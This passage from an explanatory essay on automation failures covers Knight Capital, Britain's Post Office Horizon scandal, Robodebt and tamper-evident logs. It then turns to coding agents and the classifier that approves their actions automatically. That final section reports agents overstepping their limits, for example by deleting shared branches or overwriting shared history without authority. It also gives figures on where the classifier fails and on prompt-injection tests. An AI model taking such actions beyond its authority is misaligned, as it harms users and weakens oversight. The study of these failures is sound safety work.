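When Knight stopped the orders, it still held the $6.65 billion of unwanted positions. It owned shares in 80 stocks and had sold shares it did not own in 74 others, so it would have to buy or borrow those shares to deliver them. Selling a large holding quickly tends to push the price down, and buying back many shares quickly tends to push it up. Waiting might have allowed better prices, but it would have exposed the firm to further market moves when its capital was already under strain.

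The losses brought Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013) reports that Knight's shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days. Getco, a rival firm, helped rescue Knight and merged with it the year after the losses.

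Orders already sent are another problem, because they can execute before a cancellation reaches the exchange. Knight averaged almost 1,500 trades per second, so a delay of a tenth of a second would have let through about 150 more. If a position limit doesn't count outstanding orders, a firm can exceed it after the firm has tried to stop trading. Knight's limits for some trading groups had this flaw.

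Even a strategy that is working correctly can be unsafe to stop halfway. Suppose a program buys shares and immediately sells a futures contract whose value moves with them, so that gains on one offset losses on the other. If the kill function stops the program between the two trades, the firm owns the shares without that protection. The EU regulation therefore requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market, and to have another way to manage the remaining orders and positions.

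Cancelling completed trades can transfer the loss to people who did nothing wrong, because an exchange can't reverse the decisions they made based on those trades. Suppose an investor sells 1,000 shares to Knight for $11 each and spends the $11,000 on shares in another company. An hour later, the exchange cancels the sale, and the first company's shares are now worth $10. The investor has shares worth $10,000 and still owes $11,000 for the second purchase. But leaving the trades in place also affects other participants. The SEC found that Knight's trading had given some of them worse prices than they would otherwise have received, and others better ones.

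### Do circuit breakers calm markets?

American exchanges introduced circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987. According to *Critical Market Crashes*, supporters argue that a pause gives brokers time to contact clients and get new instructions or more money to cover their losses, and that it makes clear that a market can absorb only a limited amount of one-sided trading. Critics answer that a halt traps people who want to sell, prevents the market from finding a price, and encourages people to trade before it begins.

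The last objection describes the "magnet effect", in which trading accelerates as the price approaches a limit. A trader who wants to sell must compare the benefit of waiting with the danger of being locked in. If *p* is the probability of a halt before the trader can sell, *c* the cost of being trapped and *b* the benefit of waiting when no halt occurs, it is better to sell now if:

*p* × *c* > (1 − *p*) × *b*

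Suppose a trader would get a 0.5 percent better price by waiting, but would lose 5 percent if trapped by a halt. The trader should sell once the probability of a halt exceeds 0.5 / 5.5, or about 9 percent. Those sales push the price closer to the limit, which raises the probability for everyone else. If a shorter halt reduced the loss from being trapped to 1 percent, the trader could wait until the probability reached 33 percent. This suggests that shorter halts should attract less early selling, although they also give people less time to reconsider.

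The evidence on price limits and circuit breakers is mixed. Price limits stop a stock from trading beyond a set price, and *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) describes earlier findings on them as controversial. It cites simulations in which limits interfered with trading and caused volatility to spill over, and a study of the Tehran exchange in which institutional investors contributed more than other investors to the magnet effect, where prices are drawn toward a limit as they near it. *Critical Market Crashes* notes that France, Switzerland and Israel had strict circuit breakers in 1987 and still suffered some of the largest cumulative losses. Three countries are too few to show that the breakers made the losses worse, but the losses are consistent with the paper's argument that large falls build up over several days, which a brief halt may only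 interrupt.

Researchers have trouble isolating the effect of an approaching halt because prices near a limit are usually moving fast already. Heavy trading near the limit could come from fear of the halt or from the news that moved the price. In a simulated market, researchers can run the same shock under different market rules, and *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) uses such a model. However, simulated traders can rush to beat a halt only if they are programmed to anticipate it, so the model's design may partly determine the result.

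This uncertainty does not apply to a limit inside a single firm. Outside traders normally cannot see how close a broker's router is to its own position limit, so they have no reason to rush to trade before the router reaches it.

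## The Post Office Horizon system: records that the accused could not inspect

Knight Capital's faulty router lost the firm's own money, and investigators could later use the firm's records to work out what each server had done. Horizon, the accounting system of Britain's state-owned Post Office, harmed other people for years. When Horizon wrongly showed that a branch was short of cash, the Post Office demanded the money from the sub-postmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch, and often prosecuted them. Courts convicted about 1,000 people, who could not inspect the records that might have cleared them.

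### How a branch came up short

ICL, a British computer company owned by Fujitsu of Japan, built Horizon, and the Post Office began installing it across the country in 1999. Clerks entered every sale, payment and cash delivery at the counter, and Horizon calculated how much cash the branch should hold. At the end of each accounting period, the sub-postmaster counted the cash and entered the total. If a branch started with £20,000, took in £15,000 and paid out £12,000, the balance should be £23,000. If the sub-postmaster counted £21,000, Horizon reported a shortfall of £2,000.

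A clerk might have stolen the £2,000 or handed it to a customer by mistake. Horizon might also have recorded a transaction wrongly, in which case no money was missing. Recounting the cash could not show which had happened, because the sub-postmaster had only Horizon's figure to compare the total with.

The contract made sub-postmasters liable for losses caused by their carelessness or error, but in practice the Post Office expected them to make up any shortfall. They had to pay it, or accept it as a debt, before they could start the next accounting period. They could not dispute the figure on screen. They could ring a helpline, and many remember its staff telling them that nobody else had this problem.

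*Alan Bates and Others v Post Office Limited* (2019), Mr Justice Fraser's High Court judgment in a claim by 555 sub-postmasters, describes how software faults created false shortfalls. At Dalmellington in Scotland in 2015, a user recorded a delivery of £8,000 to a small outreach branch. The screen did not change when the user pressed Enter, so the user pressed it again, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times. Its records therefore showed £32,000 where there was £8,000, a false shortfall of £24,000. Fujitsu found 112 such incidents at 88 branches over five years.

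Another fault made a shortfall vanish from the branch's screen, but not from the central records, if a user cancelled at a certain point while dealing with it. Post Office and Fujitsu staff met to discuss this in 2010. According to notes of the meeting, they worried that news of the fault would damage branches' confidence in Horizon and affect court cases. One option was for Fujitsu to write a correction into the branch accounts, but staff noted that this could lead to questions about tampering.

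In the original version of Horizon, Fujitsu's support staff could insert, alter or delete transactions in a branch's accounts from their own offices, without the sub-postmaster knowing. Some of the transactions they inserted looked as though somebody in the branch had entered them. The Post Office denied for years that Fujitsu could do this, and corrected its position only during the court case.

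Fraser concluded that the original version, which ran until 2010, was "not remotely robust". He found that its replacement, Horizon Online, was somewhat better but still had many faults, and thought a later version introduced in 2017 was much better still.

The Post Office had argued that Horizon was robust and therefore extremely unlikely to have caused a shortfall in any particular branch, but a system can be right at almost every branch and still cause many of the shortfalls that appear. Suppose that in one year, faults create a large false shortfall at one branch in 1,000, and theft by the sub-postmaster creates a real one at another branch in 1,000. Among 12,000 branches, that makes 12 false shortfalls and 12 real ones. Horizon is free of serious faults at 99.9 percent of branches, but half the sub-postmasters with large shortfalls are innocent. As with hospital alarms, a low error rate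 does not show that a particular report is correct, so the court should compare how rare faults are with how rare theft is.

### From a shortfall to a conviction

In England and Wales, the Post Office usually investigated and prosecuted these cases itself, although it was also the supposed victim. A branch could not start a new accounting period without settling its accounts, so a sub-postmaster who could not pay a shortfall had a strong reason to enter a false cash total. Doing so could be the crime of false accounting, even if the shortfall was only an error in Horizon.

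Josephine Hamilton, who ran a village shop and post office in Hampshire, was in this position. The Court of Appeal's *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Limited* (2021) recounts that the Post Office's own investigator had found no evidence of theft. The Post Office charged her with theft anyway, then dropped the charge when she pleaded guilty to false accounting. It was unwilling to accept a plea in which she blamed the computer for the loss.

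Hamilton was one of 42 people whose appeals the court heard together. Middle Temple's *Abuse at the Post Office* notes that the court quashed 39 of the convictions because the prosecutions were an abuse of process. In those cases, the Post Office had treated a shortfall on Horizon as proof of a real loss and proceeded as if the accused had to disprove it. That reversed the burden of proof, because a prosecutor must normally prove that money is missing before asking who took it. In the other three cases, the court found that the prosecution had not depended on Horizon being reliable.

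### What the accused could not see

A sub-postmaster needed more than the branch's printouts to show that Horizon was wrong. Fujitsu kept the detailed record of what each user had entered, and when, in an archive. A defendant had to ask the Post Office, the opponent in the case, to request it from Fujitsu. The Post Office's contract covered a set number of requests each year, and Fujitsu charged for any beyond that, so the prosecutor had a financial reason to ask for less. In some cases the Post Office never obtained the data, and in others it gave defendants only part of what they had asked for.

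Fujitsu's engineers could inspect Horizon, but this did not help the accused, who had no such access to the system and could not choose who inspected it on their behalf.

Even with access to the archive, a sub-postmaster could not have learned which faults Fujitsu already knew about. Fujitsu described these in a Known Error Log, which its support staff used to recognise problems when branches called. During the 2019 litigation, the Post Office first questioned whether the log existed and then whether it was relevant. The log was among the most useful evidence in the trial because experts could match its entries to branches with unexplained losses.

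The Post Office also withheld legal advice it had received. In July 2013 a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised that Fujitsu's main expert witness had known of faults in Horizon and had not disclosed them to the courts. The Post Office began weekly meetings to collect reports of problems, and Clarke soon learned that someone had ordered the minutes to be shredded. He advised that shredding them would breach the Post Office's duties as a prosecutor. Convicted sub-postmasters did not learn of his advice until 2020.

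In the first volume of his report, Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chaired the public inquiry, similarly concluded that Post Office leaders should have known Horizon made errors, yet "maintained the fiction" that its figures could be trusted (Payne, 2025, *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*). Sub-postmasters were easier to blame because they were closest to the shortfalls Horizon showed, much as the safety driver in Tempe was closest to the crash.

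### The presumption that computers work

English law also helped the Post Office. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that courts presume a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Defendants in Horizon trials needed evidence of a fault to rebut this presumption, and that evidence was in the archive and the Known Error Log.

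Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had previously required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that nobody had misused the computer and that it had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the output. Parliament repealed the section in 1999 on the recommendation of the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform. Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Bill* reports that Lord Arbuthnot, who has campaigned for sub-postmasters since he was Hamilton's MP, told the House of Lords that the repeal happened partly because the Post Office had asked for it.

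From January to April 2025 the government invited evidence on whether to change the presumption. The justice minister Sarah Sackman criticised "no questions asked" acceptance of digital evidence in a statement (Ministry of Justice, 2025). The lawyer Stephen Mason, a specialist in electronic evidence, argued against the presumption in his response, *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (Mason, 2025).

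The government had announced no decision by February 2026, when Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would restore section 69. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that she withdrew it after the minister replied, but asked the government to return with a proposal at the bill's next stage. Later that month another minister, Lord Stockwood, said work was under way to bring the issue to its "logical conclusion", according to GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*. The bill became law in May as the UK Parliament's *Victims and Courts Act 2026* (2026). In September the ministry's page still listed the call for evidence as closed with no published outcome, so the presumption appears to remain in force.

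Restoring section 69 might not prevent another Horizon. Before Horizon, some branches used accounting software called Capture, which probably also created false shortfalls. Patricia Owen, a sub-postmistress who used it, denied stealing £6,000, but a court convicted her in 1998, while section 69 was still in force. Flinders reports in *UK government risks ‘perpetuating’ Post Office injustice through response to Capture appeals* that the body that reviews possible miscarriages of justice sent her case to the Court of Appeal in 2025, 22 years after her death. Courts had allowed people without technical expertise to confirm that a computer was working, so a Fujitsu witness willing to vouch for Horizon could probably have satisfied section 69.

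The Law Commission also had practical reasons for wanting the change. Most errors came from what people typed in, and a prosecutor could struggle to prove that every part of a complex network had worked, even when nobody seriously doubted the result. If the old rule returned for all computer evidence, a defendant could demand proof about every shop till and telephone bill.

A better rule might start with disclosure. Paul Marshall and colleagues, a group of lawyers and computer scientists including Mason, proposed that anyone relying on computer evidence should first hand over the system's known errors, its record of changes and the results of any audits. If these gave grounds for doubt, that party would have to prove that the system was reliable. This would probably have helped Horizon's victims more than a general statement that Horizon worked, because it would have revealed the error log.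 But it still depends on the prosecutor being honest about what records exist, and the Post Office had broken disclosure duties that already applied.

Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* describes revelations in August 2025 that the courts service had covered up a fault in its own software that caused evidence to disappear or appear to be missing.

### Convictions, redress and deaths

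Williams put the number of people prosecuted and convicted in the UK at about 1,000. A lower figure of more than 700 usually counts only the Post Office's own prosecutions. More than 100 people won appeals. In 2024, after a television drama made the scandal famous, the government introduced legislation to overturn about 900 more convictions.

Many others paid to cover false shortfalls, lost their branches or went bankrupt without being prosecuted. About 10,000 people were eligible for redress when the first volume appeared in July 2025, according to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*, and Williams expected the number to rise. The government had paid out more than £1 billion by June 2025. People whose convictions the courts or Parliament had overturned could accept a fixed £600,000 or ask for a full assessment of their losses. Certain others had the same choice, but their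 fixed sum was £75,000.

Williams found a "real possibility" that Horizon had contributed to 13 suicides, and warned that there might be others nobody had reported. Another 59 people told the inquiry that they had contemplated suicide because of their experience, and ten of them had attempted it. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) calls the effect on people's lives "disastrous".

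A wrong ledger balance is easy to correct within a week, but each later step makes recovery harder. Once the sub-postmaster has paid, somebody must work out how much to refund. After a conviction, an apology and a payment cannot restore lost years or a reputation in a small village. Lord Beamish, another campaigner, told the Lords about a couple in Northumberland who lost a thriving business and waited nearly 30 years for the letter that cleared the wife's name. Her neighbours still thought of her as the woman who stole from the post office.

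The inquiry has not yet published its findings on who was responsible. In *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (Williams, 2026), a statement of 8 July, the chairman said he would publish the remaining five volumes together because the events in them were closely linked, and that he was "still some months away". He must first write to everyone he intends to criticise and consider their replies. The report had not appeared by late November.

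Police are also investigating possible crimes. Rowe reports in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* that they have interviewed 12 of their 15 main suspects under caution and are preparing files for prosecutors. Earlier in the year, the commander in charge had estimated that the files would be ready in late 2027 or early 2028 if he had 210 investigators, but he has 135.

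### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme created false debts without any software malfunction. From 2015 to 2019, the government used it to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. Claimants reported their earnings every fortnight, but tax office records showed only their total for a longer period, often a year. The scheme divided that total evenly across the fortnights and treated the average as evidence of what the person had earned in each.

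Suppose a student earns A$13,000 in the first half of a year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the second half. Spread over 26 fortnights, that is A$500 each, including the 13 fortnights in which the student earned nothing. If the rules let a person earn A$100 a fortnight and reduce the benefit by 50 cents for each dollar above that, the scheme calculates an overpayment of:

13 × (500 − 100) × 0.5 = A$2,600

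The student owes nothing. Before Robodebt, officials who found such a mismatch would often check the earnings, such as by asking the employer. The new scheme dropped most of these checks and asked the recipient to explain the difference, sometimes with payslips several years old. If the person did not reply or could not find the payslips, the government often used the average to calculate a debt. Like the Post Office, it had made individuals disprove its calculation. A welfare recipient who still had old payslips had some independent evidence, which most sub-postmasters lacked.

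The government conceded in a 2019 court case that a debt based on averaging alone was unlawful. It had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from more than 400,000 people. In 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement that included refunds, cancelled debts and A$112 million in compensation. In 2023 the Royal Commission into the scheme called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned as early as 2014 that averaging might need a change in the law, and that officials had left this out of the advice ministers considered. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million, subject to the court's approval.

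### One case at a time

Horizon duplicated a delivery without notice, which is an example of quiet automation. Fujitsu's staff did something similar when they changed a branch's accounts remotely. The affected person eventually saw a shortfall, but not the event that caused it.

People who each see one unexplained shortfall have little chance of recognising a common fault. The Post Office had roughly 11,500 branches when the Dalmellington fault affected 88 of them. Suppose an affected sub-postmaster asked ten others, chosen at random, whether they had seen the same thing. The chance that at least one had is:

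1 − (1 − 87 / 11,499)¹⁰ = 7 percent

So 93 percent of those who asked would find nobody else with the same problem, and might reasonably conclude that they had made a mistake. Shame about the missing money and fear of prosecution made subpostmasters less likely to ask. Fujitsu could find the pattern by searching its records for deliveries with the same identification number.

Each judge or jury, like each sub-postmaster, saw only one defendant and one branch, and each conviction made the next defendant's guilt seem more plausible. The pattern became visible outside the Post Office after the magazine Computer Weekly published seven sub-postmasters' stories in 2009 and Alan Bates, a former sub-postmaster, helped organise a campaign group.

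The operator of an automated system that needs little attention can spot patterns sooner by counting disputes across all users and giving the counts to someone who does not depend on the system's reputation. When engineers find a fault, they can search for every account it could have affected and write to the owners, instead of correcting only the case that led them to it. Some people will receive a letter about a fault that never affected them, but that does much less harm than leaving a false debt uncorrected.

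### What a record needs to contain

A log is a time-stamped record of what a system observed, decided and did. Its designer has to think about the questions that a person will ask if the result looks wrong. For the duplicated delivery at Dalmellington, a usable record might contain the following, with invented details:

| Part of the record | Example | What a sub-postmaster could check |
|---|---|---|
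| Inputs | Enter pressed at 10:02:11; cash bag number 4471 | Whether the same bag appears more than once |
| Software version | Counter program 8.2 | Whether that version has a known fault |
| Decision | Accepted as a new delivery | Why the program did not reject a repeated bag number |
| Actor | Clerk 3 at counter 2 | Whether somebody outside the branch made the entry |
| Effect | Expected cash raised by £8,000 | Which entry created the shortfall |
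| Correction | New entry lowers expected cash by £8,000; reason and name given | Who changed the balance, when and why |

The last line follows ordinary bookkeeping practice, in which a clerk corrects an error by adding an entry that reverses it. If Fujitsu's staff had overwritten the false deliveries, the balance would have been right, but the accounts would have shown no sign of the fault. Adding a new entry keeps both the error and the repair visible. The name must identify the person who made the change, so support staff cannot share an account or use a branch's account.

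The person affected also needs access to this record in a readable form, early enough to dispute the result and without paying the opponent for it. A sub-postmaster who could have searched a month of entries by bag number might have found the four identical deliveries in a few minutes. More complicated faults would still require an expert, who would need the error log and probably the software.

### A log that reveals alterations

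Whoever runs a computer can normally change its files, including its logs. A tamper-evident log lets other people detect such changes. Each entry includes a *hash*, a short digital fingerprint calculated from the contents of the previous entry.

Real hashes are long, but a toy version shows how this works. Each entry's fingerprint is calculated from a sum: 31 times the previous fingerprint plus 17 times the amount in pounds. The fingerprint is the remainder when that sum is divided by 997. The first entry has no predecessor, so it carries an agreed starting value of 1. For an £8,000 delivery, the sum is 31 × 1 + 17 × 8,000 = 136,031. Dividing by 997 leaves a remainder of 439, which the second entry then carries.

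| Entry | Amount | Previous fingerprint it carries | Its own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cash delivered | £8,000 | 1 | 439 |
| 2. Pension paid | £120 | 439 | 694 |
| 3. Stamps sold | £450 | 694 | 251 |

Suppose somebody changes the pension payment to £1,200. An auditor who recalculates the second entry's fingerprint gets 31 × 439 + 17 × 1,200 = 34,009, which leaves a remainder of 111. The third entry still contains 694, so the auditor knows somebody altered the log.

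A careful forger would change the third entry to carry 111, which changes that entry's fingerprint from 251 to 124. In a longer log, the forger would have to recalculate every later entry too, but a computer can do that in moments. So the chain protects the log only if somebody else has a copy of a fingerprint made before the alteration. If the sub-postmaster's nightly receipt shows 251, the forged log won't match it. The sub-postmaster doesn't need to store the whole log, because the last fingerprint depends on everything before it.

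Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, who worked on linked time stamps in the early 1990s, made that copy public. Their company printed a fingerprint every week in the classified advertisements of the New York Times, so a forger would have had to alter newspapers in libraries and homes as well.

The toy hash is too weak for real use. A payment of £1,117 gives the same fingerprint as £120, so a forger could substitute one for the other without breaking the chain. SHA-256, a standard hash, has 2²⁵⁶ possible values (a 78-digit number), and nobody has published a practical way to find two inputs that produce the same value.

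### False and missing entries

A hash chain can reveal changes to old entries, but it can't reveal that an entry was false when it was added. At Dalmellington, all four deliveries would have received correct hashes, and the auditor would have found no sign of alteration, although three of the deliveries never happened. The same applies if a support engineer adds a new transaction under a branch's name.

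Fujitsu's archive already used checksums, a simpler form of fingerprint, to detect changes to stored records. Fujitsu staff described these checks in statements for prosecutions. The checks were evidence that the archive had preserved what Horizon recorded, but courts could easily mistake them for evidence that Horizon had correctly recorded what happened in the branch.

A chain also cannot show that a log is complete. If a program never records an event, the chain has nothing to fingerprint. Somebody could also delete the most recent entries, and the shorter chain would still look valid until an auditor compared it with an outside copy. Numbering the entries at the counter and sending the latest number elsewhere helps reveal missing ones. To find false entries, an auditor needs outside information, such as the cash depot's record of how many bags it sent. A mass balance would have given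 the operators at Milford Haven a similar check.

### Privacy and cost

A detailed log of a post office counter also records which customers collected which benefits and how quickly each clerk worked. An employer could use it to monitor staff, and a thief could use it to find people who collect large amounts of cash. Collecting less information reduces these dangers. To investigate a duplicated delivery, an auditor needs the bag number and the clerk's identity, but not the names of that morning's customers.

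Deletion is harder to reconcile with a tamper-evident log, because removing an old entry breaks the chain. A designer can store personal details separately and put only their fingerprint in the log. Deleting the details later then leaves the chain intact, because the fingerprint stays. However, somebody might guess a name and amount, calculate the fingerprint and see whether it matches. To prevent this, the program adds a long random number to the details before calculating the fingerprint, and deletes that number along with them.

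The designer must still choose how long to keep the details. Arbuthnot pointed out that former Capture users cannot be expected to have kept documents for more than 25 years, yet they need evidence to appeal. Keeping every customer's details that long would be hard to justify. A reasonable compromise is to delete routine records after several years but keep any that relate to a disputed shortfall, a debt or a prosecution until the person affected has had a full chance to challenge it.

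Storing records costs less than paying people to retrieve and explain them. If a network handles six million transactions a day and each needs 1,000 bytes, a year of records takes up about 2.2 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. Suppose an independent analysis cost £10,000, and all 10,000 people eligible for redress had received one when they first disputed a shortfall. The total would have been £100 million, about a tenth of what the government had paid them by June 2025.

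A larger log could also have made things worse if the Post Office alone had controlled it. Prosecutors already impressed courts with long printouts from Horizon, and more detail could have made a false shortfall more convincing. Money for better records is therefore best spent first on giving the person affected a copy of the records and somebody independent to explain them. Some laws now require such logs for certain AI systems, although they differ on who may see them.

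## Coding agents: from approving each action to stepping in

Coding agents often show the user an action and wait for permission before going ahead. These requests can arrive every few seconds, and many users stop reading them closely, which is known as approval fatigue. In at least one widely used agent, software now approves most actions by default, and users step in when something seems to be going wrong.

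### How a coding agent works

A coding agent combines an AI model with a program that can read files, edit them and run commands. The user types a goal, such as fixing a failing test, and the program sends it to the model with a list of available tools. The model replies with a tool call, such as a command that runs the test. The program carries out the call and returns the result, and the model chooses its next call. This loop continues until the model outputs a message that it has finished or a question for the user, or until the user interrupts it.

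In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) call the program surrounding the model the harness. It holds the passwords, sets the limits and saves checkpoints, so it determines what the model can do. In a permission request, the harness holds a tool call until the user allows or denies it.

Even a careful reader can misjudge a request. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean && make", which programmers use to delete temporary files and rebuild a program. The first half runs whatever instructions a file in the project lists under "clean". In one of the paper's two example projects, those instructions delete only the temporary files, but in the other, the same request deletes the source code and its entire history.

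### How people answer permission requests

Most of the published data concern Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Users accept 93 percent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. That figure alone doesn't show that users are careless, because if 998 of every 1,000 requests are harmless, a perfectly careful user will accept 99.8 percent of all requests. To find out which dangerous requests users miss, researchers have to plant some.

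Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after they had answered 50 or more requests.

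The decline resembles the one in Mackworth's Clock Test, but fatigue within a session explains only part of the problem, because the testers missed most of the dangerous commands from the beginning. They may already have been in the habit of approving requests without reading them closely. They may also have been less careful than they would be at work, because a mistake in the test environment could not damage anything of their own.

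Programmers describe themselves as more careful than that. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent skim them, and 20.6 percent approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests."

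About three-quarters of the volunteers said they checked requests more carefully when an agent wanted to write or delete something or gain higher privileges, and 56.1 percent said they would never give an agent full administrative control of a machine. Almost all were comfortable with requests that only read files. Because the volunteers were describing their own habits, the results probably overstate how carefully people read requests. Still, they suggest that a harness could stop asking for approval of actions people consider harmless with little loss of protection.

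### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people's habits change as they use Claude Code. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, but users could turn this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40 percent.

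Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with about 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic concluded that experienced users still oversaw the agent, but had moved from approving actions to monitoring the work and stepping in. The independent survey by Salerno and colleagues is consistent with this, as 69.2 percent of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents while the agents are working.

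In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent). The next most common reason was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 percent). Others had enough help already, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. None of the common reasons was that the agent was about to do something harmful. Interruptions therefore show that people are paying some attention, but not that they would catch a dangerous command in time.

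Most turns are too short to test a user's vigilance, with a median of about 45 seconds. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. A user who watches a turn that long for a rare mistake is doing much the same work as Mackworth's participants.

The agent also stops on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Offering a choice between approaches accounted for 35 percent of its stops, and getting approval or confirmation before acting accounted for 11 percent. These pauses take less of the user's attention than constant monitoring, but they only help if the model detects its own uncertainty, so an agent that has confidently misunderstood an instruction will not pause.

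Anthropic also analysed 998,481 individual tool calls that customers' own software had made through its public service. Only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer. That is a small share of actions but not necessarily of tasks. If irreversible actions occurred at random, the chance that a task of 100 actions included at least one would be:

1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ = 55 percent

In practice they probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so the share of tasks would be lower.

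All of these figures come from one company, Anthropic, whose own model, Claude, labelled the reasons, the complexity and the reversibility. The study did not measure whether people interrupted at the right moments. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

### Letting software approve

Anthropic's auto mode replaces most permission requests with an automatic decision. It sorts actions into three tiers:

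| Tier | Examples | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading and searching files; actions that the user's own narrow rules allow | Runs at once |
| 2 | Editing files inside the project | Runs at once, because version control keeps the earlier text |
| 3 | Shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project, starting other agents | A classifier decides |

The classifier is a second AI model that works in two stages. The first stage gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons through the same information before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage rarely runs.

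The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes the results of earlier tool calls, because a web page or file may contain hidden instructions meant to hijack the agent. As a result, the classifier cannot always check where a detail came from. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found the job's name in a list or made it up.

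When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach. After three consecutive blocks, or 20 in a session, the harness stops the agent and asks the user. If no user is available, the harness ends the process.

Anthropic tested this arrangement on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real cases of "overeager" behaviour, in which the agent did more than the user wanted. In one such incident, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on a program). The agent deleted branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own computer. Auto mode blocked 0.4 percent of the harmless actions and missed 17 percent of the overeager ones.

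Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 20 are dangerous. That frequency is an assumption, as Anthropic has not published one. The table applies its error rates:

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions missed, out of 20 | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 9,980 | 848 | 40 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 2% | 29% |

The second stage removes about 800 false blocks but lets through two more dangerous actions. Most of the remaining blocks are still false, for the same reason that most hospital alarms are. False blocks matter less than false hospital alarms because they go to the agent, which usually finds another way after a single retry. In a very long session, however, they can add up. At a false-block rate of 0.4 percent, about 5,000 harmless actions would produce 20 false blocks, and the user would be called in although nothing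 dangerous had happened.

The 17 percent represents about nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. The sample also contains only actions that an employee refused or that somebody flagged later, which leaves out any harm that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code), and the agent might then overwrite the shared history. The request is related to that action but doesn't authorise it. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but each change did more harm than good.

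### Is the classifier better than a person?

Anthropic ran auto mode on the same dangerous commands that it had planted among the 1,053 testers' requests. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent, while the testers blocked 143. The testers caught only six that auto mode missed. Having them approve every action as well would have taken up their time and raised the share caught only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

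Real sessions showed a similar pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because people chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work. It also doesn't show how often sessions in each mode were flagged.

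Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepted that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but pointed out that 11 percent of the dangerous commands still got through. He worries more about hidden instructions than about accidents. Anthropic commissioned another company to test such attacks against its latest models in auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded, with ten attempts at each of 72 scenarios. If the 72 scenarios are treated as independent, the 3/*n* rule means that this result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4 percent. Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and doubted that any classifier could stop an agent from installing a harmful package if a project's instructions presented it as a normal step in running the tests.

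A stress test by other researchers gave much worse results. They wrote 128 requests that were deliberately vague about what the agent should change or how much of it. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the agent took 142 actions that exceeded its authority, and auto mode missed 115 of them, or 81 percent. Some of these actions never reach the classifier, such as edits inside the project, but auto mode missed 70 percent even in the third tier. The test concentrated on the kind of ambiguity that Anthropic had identified as the classifier's main weakness, so 81 percent is not an estimate for ordinary work. The results do show how much auto mode depends on clear requests. If a user names the three branches to delete, the classifier can check the agent's command against those names.

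The right comparison also depends on what a user would do otherwise. In Anthropic's August data, 25 percent of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks. For those users, a classifier that misses 17 percent of dangerous actions is a large improvement. Anthropic says it might be a step backwards for someone who actually reads every request.

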